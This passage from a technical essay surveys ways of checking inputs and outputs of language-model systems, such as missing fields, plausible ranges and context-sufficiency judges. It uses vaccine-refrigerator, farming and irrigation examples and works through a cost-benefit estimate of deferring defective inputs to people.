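| Agreement | 5 °C on one thermometer, 12 °C on another | Two thermometers in the same cold corner | Ask staff to read both |
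| Sufficiency | Hourly readings that can't show what happened in between | A complete but false record | Answer "cannot tell" |

According to tianpan.co, a program should check that every field the prompt template uses has a value. The essay claims that few teams do this because different people usually own the template and the code that collects the data. The program also has to recognise every form of blank, including an empty string and the words "None", "null" and "NaN".

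Sometimes more than one set of fields will do. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)*, describe a system that drafts damage reports for medical devices. Before it calls the model, a rule requires one of two combinations:

- device type, serial number and category
- category, damage description and the party involved

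A missing serial number therefore doesn't block a report that has the second combination. If the text contains a safety-critical term, the report also needs a failure type and a regulatory risk category. Failing some rules blocks the report, while failing others only produces a warning. The rules mostly check whether a field is present, so a wrong serial number can pass.

Type checks are easy to write in ordinary code. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a simulator for agents that call software services. Its rules accept the text "42" where a service expects a whole number but reject a true-or-false value. They also reject unknown fields, and return an error message without calling the language model. Rejecting unknown fields helps catch renamed ones, because a renamed field appears as one missing field and one unknown field. A type check would still accept the refrigerator's 41, which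 has no unit, so the program also has to require one.

The range a program accepts as plausible must be wider than the safe range. A broken refrigerator warms up only to about room temperature, so 41 °C is suspicious in most clinics, but 14 °C is a dangerous temperature that the system must report. A program that rejected everything outside 2 to 8 °C as a sensor fault would suppress alarms about real danger. Checking many records together catches other faults. The tianpan.co essay suggests watching for a sudden rise in blanks or a tenfold shift in a field's values, and a sensor stuck at 5 °C would stand out because its readings never vary.

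The age limit depends on how fast the value can change. An hour-old temperature may be too old, while a year-old serial number is fine. Age checks fail when a timestamp changes meaning. If a supplier starts recording when each reading arrived instead of when the sensor took it, a reading that spent three hours in a queue looks new.

Two loggers placed side by side, each accurate to within 0.5 °C, should agree to within 1 °C. If their readings differ by more than that, at least one logger is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Letting the model decide which to trust is risky, because small models often followed the wearer's claim when it conflicted with the motion data.

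A record can pass all these checks and still not answer the question. Even if the 11:00 reading were present and normal, the refrigerator could have warmed up between readings. If the question is fixed, a program can require a reading every few minutes. But when people write their own questions, the facts needed vary with the question, so researchers have used language models to judge whether the context is sufficient.

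### Repairing, asking, deferring or applying a rule

Repairing the input is safe only when another record contains the needed information. For example, the logger's settings give the unit for the noon reading. But filling the 11:00 gap with the average of the readings before and after it would be a guess.

Asking for missing input works if someone who knows the answer is there to give it. *Raiven* (2026) describes a chart-drawing system that lists what is missing and waits until it has a chart type and valid data for each part of the chart. In an unattended job, such a system could wait indefinitely.

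The other two responses don't need an immediate reply. The program can queue the record for a person to examine. The tianpan.co essay recommends counting these records and sending alerts about them, so that people can see the fault while valid records continue to be processed. Or the program can apply a fixed rule, such as marking the vaccine "do not use" until someone has checked it. A bookshop could use a much looser rule, such as recommending its bestseller, because a poor suggestion does little harm.

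### Asking farmers for missing details

*AgroAskAI* (Cantonjos and Biswas, 2026) describes a system that advises small-scale farmers on weather and crops. Several agents built on GPT-4 divide the work, weather services supply data and a reviewer agent criticises the drafts, so the system is far from prompt-only. One agent extracts the farmer's intent, location and period from the question. If it decides that the answer depends on a location or period and finds none, the system asks the farmer for it.

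In one example, a farmer asks what weather to expect and how to manage the crops. The agent records the location as "null", the system asks for it, and the farmer replies "Kitui, Kenya". The forecast date is also blank, but the system doesn't ask about it, perhaps because a question about predicted weather normally means the next few days.

Cantonjos and Biswas report that the agent always detected a missing location or time when the question required one, but they don't say how many questions they tested. Their 20 trial inputs were for a comparison of AgroAskAI with ChatGPT and CROPWAT, an irrigation-planning program. AgroAskAI explained how to carry out water-saving measures in 13 of 20 runs, and ChatGPT in none. AgroAskAI also had weather data and a reviewer, so the comparison doesn't show whether asking for missing details helped. The researchers tested the system without the reviewer,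 but they didn't test it without any of the other agents.

The check is also narrow, because its published procedure looks only for a location and a time period. When a user asked for one way to protect crops from pests in Guatemala, the system didn't ask which crop or which pest. It recommended planting maize with beans and squash, which would not suit a coffee grower.

### Judging whether the context is sufficient

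The most useful definition of sufficient context comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which calls context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory context is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

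The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so the test can be used in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer yet. But it also counts a full set of readings from a sensor stuck at 5 °C as sufficient.

To automate the test, Joren and colleagues wrote a prompt containing one worked example and instructions based on the definition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used this prompt to label each question's context as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels for 93.0% of 115 difficult question-context pairs from standard question-answering collections, or 87.0% without the worked example.

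The published precision and recall imply that 62 of the contexts were sufficient and 53 insufficient, and that the model misclassified four of each. It therefore judged about 8% of the insufficient contexts to be sufficient. With only 115 cases, the 93% accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. None of the questions involved sensor readings.

Stopping every request with insufficient context would also discard correct answers. Leading models answered 35% to 62% of such requests correctly, including many they couldn't answer without the context, so partial information can evidently help.

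Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the answering model's confidence. A small separate model uses both signals to decide whether to give the answer or abstain, and the operator can adjust how cautious it is. The share of given answers that were correct rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The method works with hosted models, but someone has to build the small model.

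### Identifying a gap and then looking for it

Jain and Garimella (2025) argue in *Knowing What's Missing* that a direct verdict of "sufficient" or "insufficient" is unreliable when the answer requires inference. Their method makes the model name the missing fact and then checks whether it really is missing.

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads the question and context and states what information is missing. It does this five times with some randomness.
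2. Another program converts the five statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It selects the statement most similar on average to the others. If the statements have too little in common, the system can treat the context as insufficient.
3. GPT-4o searches the context for the supposedly missing fact. If it finds the fact, the context counts as sufficient. If it doesn't, the context counts as insufficient.

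Repeats are needed because single judgments are unstable. One passage reported that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question was how much the band earned from the tour. One run rated the passage sufficient, while another rated it insufficient because the total might include other income. That objection is reasonable, although the official label was "sufficient". Disagreement between runs levelled off after about four runs.

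Jain and Garimella compared the method with a single judgment by GPT-4o, made using Joren and colleagues' approach. Where they had reference answers, they first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly without any context. The table shows accuracy on seven of their eleven test sets.

| Questions | Single judgment | Identify and verify | With a strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (two-step facts) | 84.0% | 85.2% | – |
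| MuSiQue-Full (two to four steps) | 59.5% | 72.1% | – |
| BBC news | 63.9% | 78.8% | – |
| Reddit posts | 59.5% | 69.7% | – |
| Yelp reviews | 61.8% | 68.5% | – |
| SQuAD v2 (encyclopedia passages) | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval (answer removed) | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The method did best on questions that need inference and, with the verifier's default instructions, much worse on the last two sets. The verifier normally accepts reasonable inferences as evidence. For example, it accepted a passage listing companies that operate trains in Victoria as an answer to who owns the rail lines. Instructing it to accept only explicit matches raised accuracy sharply.

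Jain and Garimella report results for the strict version of the verifier on only two datasets, FaithEval and SQuAD v2. Every FaithEval context they used is insufficient, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 100%. The strict version's 90.2% on FaithEval therefore doesn't show how many sufficient contexts it would block. Its SQuAD v2 result is more reassuring because that dataset includes answerable questions.

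Monitoring probably needs the strict verifier, because a lenient one checking for the 11:00 temperature might accept "fridge fine" as reasonable grounds to infer that the reading was normal.

### When one model judges another's input

A model that checks whether the input is sufficient can make the same mistake as the model that answers. If both treat the staff note as evidence of temperature, the check won't catch the error. Both models also read the same text, so if serialization has dropped a unit, neither has access to it, whereas ordinary code can inspect the logger's settings.

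Instructions can also make the judge too lenient. *Gecko* (2026) describes a language model that checks the values an agent sends to a software tool. Its prompt includes this rule: "If uncertain about validity, default to considering the argument valid." That may be sensible for a simulated tool, where needless rejections interrupt the work, but it is the wrong default for a vaccine record. The same prompt gives 0 to 12 as a reasonable range for a clock hour, which could lead the model to reject a reading taken at 15:00.

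Using several judges improves accuracy but has a drawback. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested judges for an assistant that answers merchants' questions at the e-commerce company Shopify. Each judge decided whether a specialised agent could handle a request. If not, the judge gave one of four reasons: the request was ambiguous, it lacked necessary information, the agent lacked the capability, or the request belonged with another agent. These reasons are useful because they call for different responses. For instance, a user can supply a missing date but can't give the agent a new capability.

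Four judges were each between 88.4% and 90.4% accurate on their own. Requiring all four to agree raised accuracy to 93.1%, at about 20 times the cost of the cheapest judge. Xie and colleagues had refined the judges' instructions using the same 1,202 labelled requests on which they measured accuracy, so accuracy on new requests may be lower.

### Designs and experiments

Raiven's list of missing items, the rules for damage reports and AgroAskAI's question about location are all sensible designs, but describing them doesn't show how many wrong answers they prevent. To measure that, an evaluator would have to run the same system on the same inputs with and without each check, then compare the answers.

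Joren and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on input checks because they measured how often the final answers were right. Jain and Garimella measured how often the system correctly judged whether the input was sufficient. A system could make that judgment very well and still give poor answers to the questions it lets through.

Xie and colleagues report that the share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9% after they trained the specialised agents on requests that the judges had labelled. Some of the gain could come from the extra training on ordinary requests, which made up more than 90% of the examples. The result therefore doesn't show how much a check would help in front of a model without this training.

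### Errors prevented and cases deferred

An operator can estimate the effect of a check from a few rates. In an invented case, 10% of inputs are defective. The model gives wrong answers to 50% of defective inputs and 5% of sound ones. The check stops 80% of defective inputs and, by mistake, 5% of sound ones. For 1,000 inputs, this gives:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
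| Wrong answers without the check | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Inputs stopped by the check | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Inputs answered with the check | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Wrong answers with the check | 10 | 42.75 | 52.75 |

The error rate among answered cases falls from 9.5% to about 6.0% (52.75/875), and 12.5% of cases go to a person. Catching every defect would still leave a 5% error rate, because the model also makes mistakes on sound inputs.

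The model would have answered about 42 of the 125 deferred cases wrongly, so roughly one deferral in three prevents an error. If the person who handles the deferred cases is always right, the check is worthwhile when a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as a deferral. That is probably true for a question about a vaccine but probably not for one about a film.

The check is less useful when defects are rare. If only 1% of inputs were defective, the same check would defer about 58 cases per 1,000 and prevent between six and seven errors, or one for every nine deferrals. The error rate would fall only from 5.5% to 5.1%. An operator should therefore estimate how common defects are before adding a check that often defers sound inputs.

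The calculation also assumes that the missed defects are no more harmful than the ones the check catches. They could well be more harmful, since simple checks catch blanks and impossible values but miss plausible but false ones. If the model answered wrongly on 80% of the inputs with missed defects instead of 50%, the error rate with the check would be 6.7%.

### Checks on the model's output

A program can also check the model's output before anyone acts on it. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a server that sits between a language model and laboratory instruments. The server checks every command against the permitted units and ranges and blocks any that fail, however the model phrased them.

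Such a check can't detect a permitted command that rests on a bad reading. If a faulty thermometer shows 1 °C in a refrigerator that is really at 7 °C, a command to warm it by 3 °C may be within the limits but would still spoil the vaccine. Comparing the output with the source has the same weakness. Sigloch and Benzmüller report that their output checks detected over 83% of unsupported details such as dates and identifiers, but a wrong date copied from the source would pass.

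An output check can also compare the model's answer with an independent measurement. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, used a small neural network to monitor data from simulated aircraft engines. The network calculated an anomaly score and called a language model to diagnose the suspicious moments. Wang describes 20 of the 1,600 diagnoses as safety-critical because the model reported low or medium severity although the anomaly score was above 2.0.

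The 20 mismatches are 1.25% of the diagnoses, but the true number is probably higher. Wang also counts 99 "severity mismatches", defined in almost the same words, without explaining what separates the 20 from the rest. The 99 come only from the 113 diagnoses that scored below 0.75 on a scale that gives 0.25 each for at least two numbers, a list of key indicators, a suitable severity and a valid confidence value. A diagnosis with only the severity wrong scores 0.75, which Wang counts as good, so it is not among the 99.

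Wang proposes but doesn't test three safeguards: raising the alert automatically when the severity is too low for the anomaly score, asking again when a diagnosis cites fewer than two numbers, and sending the worst diagnoses to a person. The first would catch every such mismatch by definition, but it relies on the anomaly score, which could be wrong if an engine sensor failed.

Irrigation shows how far an output limit can depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, let a language model propose how much water a field should get, then use a simulator to test and revise the proposal. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied unanswerable mathematics problems.) Before the system acts, it reduces any amount above this limit:

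largest allowed irrigation = field capacity − water in the soil − expected rain

Field capacity is the most water the soil can hold against drainage. All quantities are in millimetres, and the limit can't fall below zero. In one of the paper's examples, field capacity is 71.8 mm, the soil holds 19.7 mm and no rain is expected, so the limit is 52.1 mm.

Removing only this safeguard raised the system's total cost, which combines water use, crop stress, runoff and drainage, from 147.2 to 259.9. But Liu and colleagues tested the system by replaying past seasons, and they don't report a test with deliberately corrupted soil readings.

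Two of the three quantities used to calculate the limit are estimates. If the soil sensor failed and reported zero, the limit would rise to 71.8 mm and allow 19.7 mm more water than the soil could hold. If the forecast predicted 30 mm of rain that never came, the limit would fall to 22.1 mm and the crop might get too little water. Liu and colleagues state that the limit doesn't guarantee that a water shortage will be avoided when the forecast is wrong. A range check on the soil sensor would catch the false zero before the system calculated the limit, but no check made that morning could show that the rain wouldn't come.
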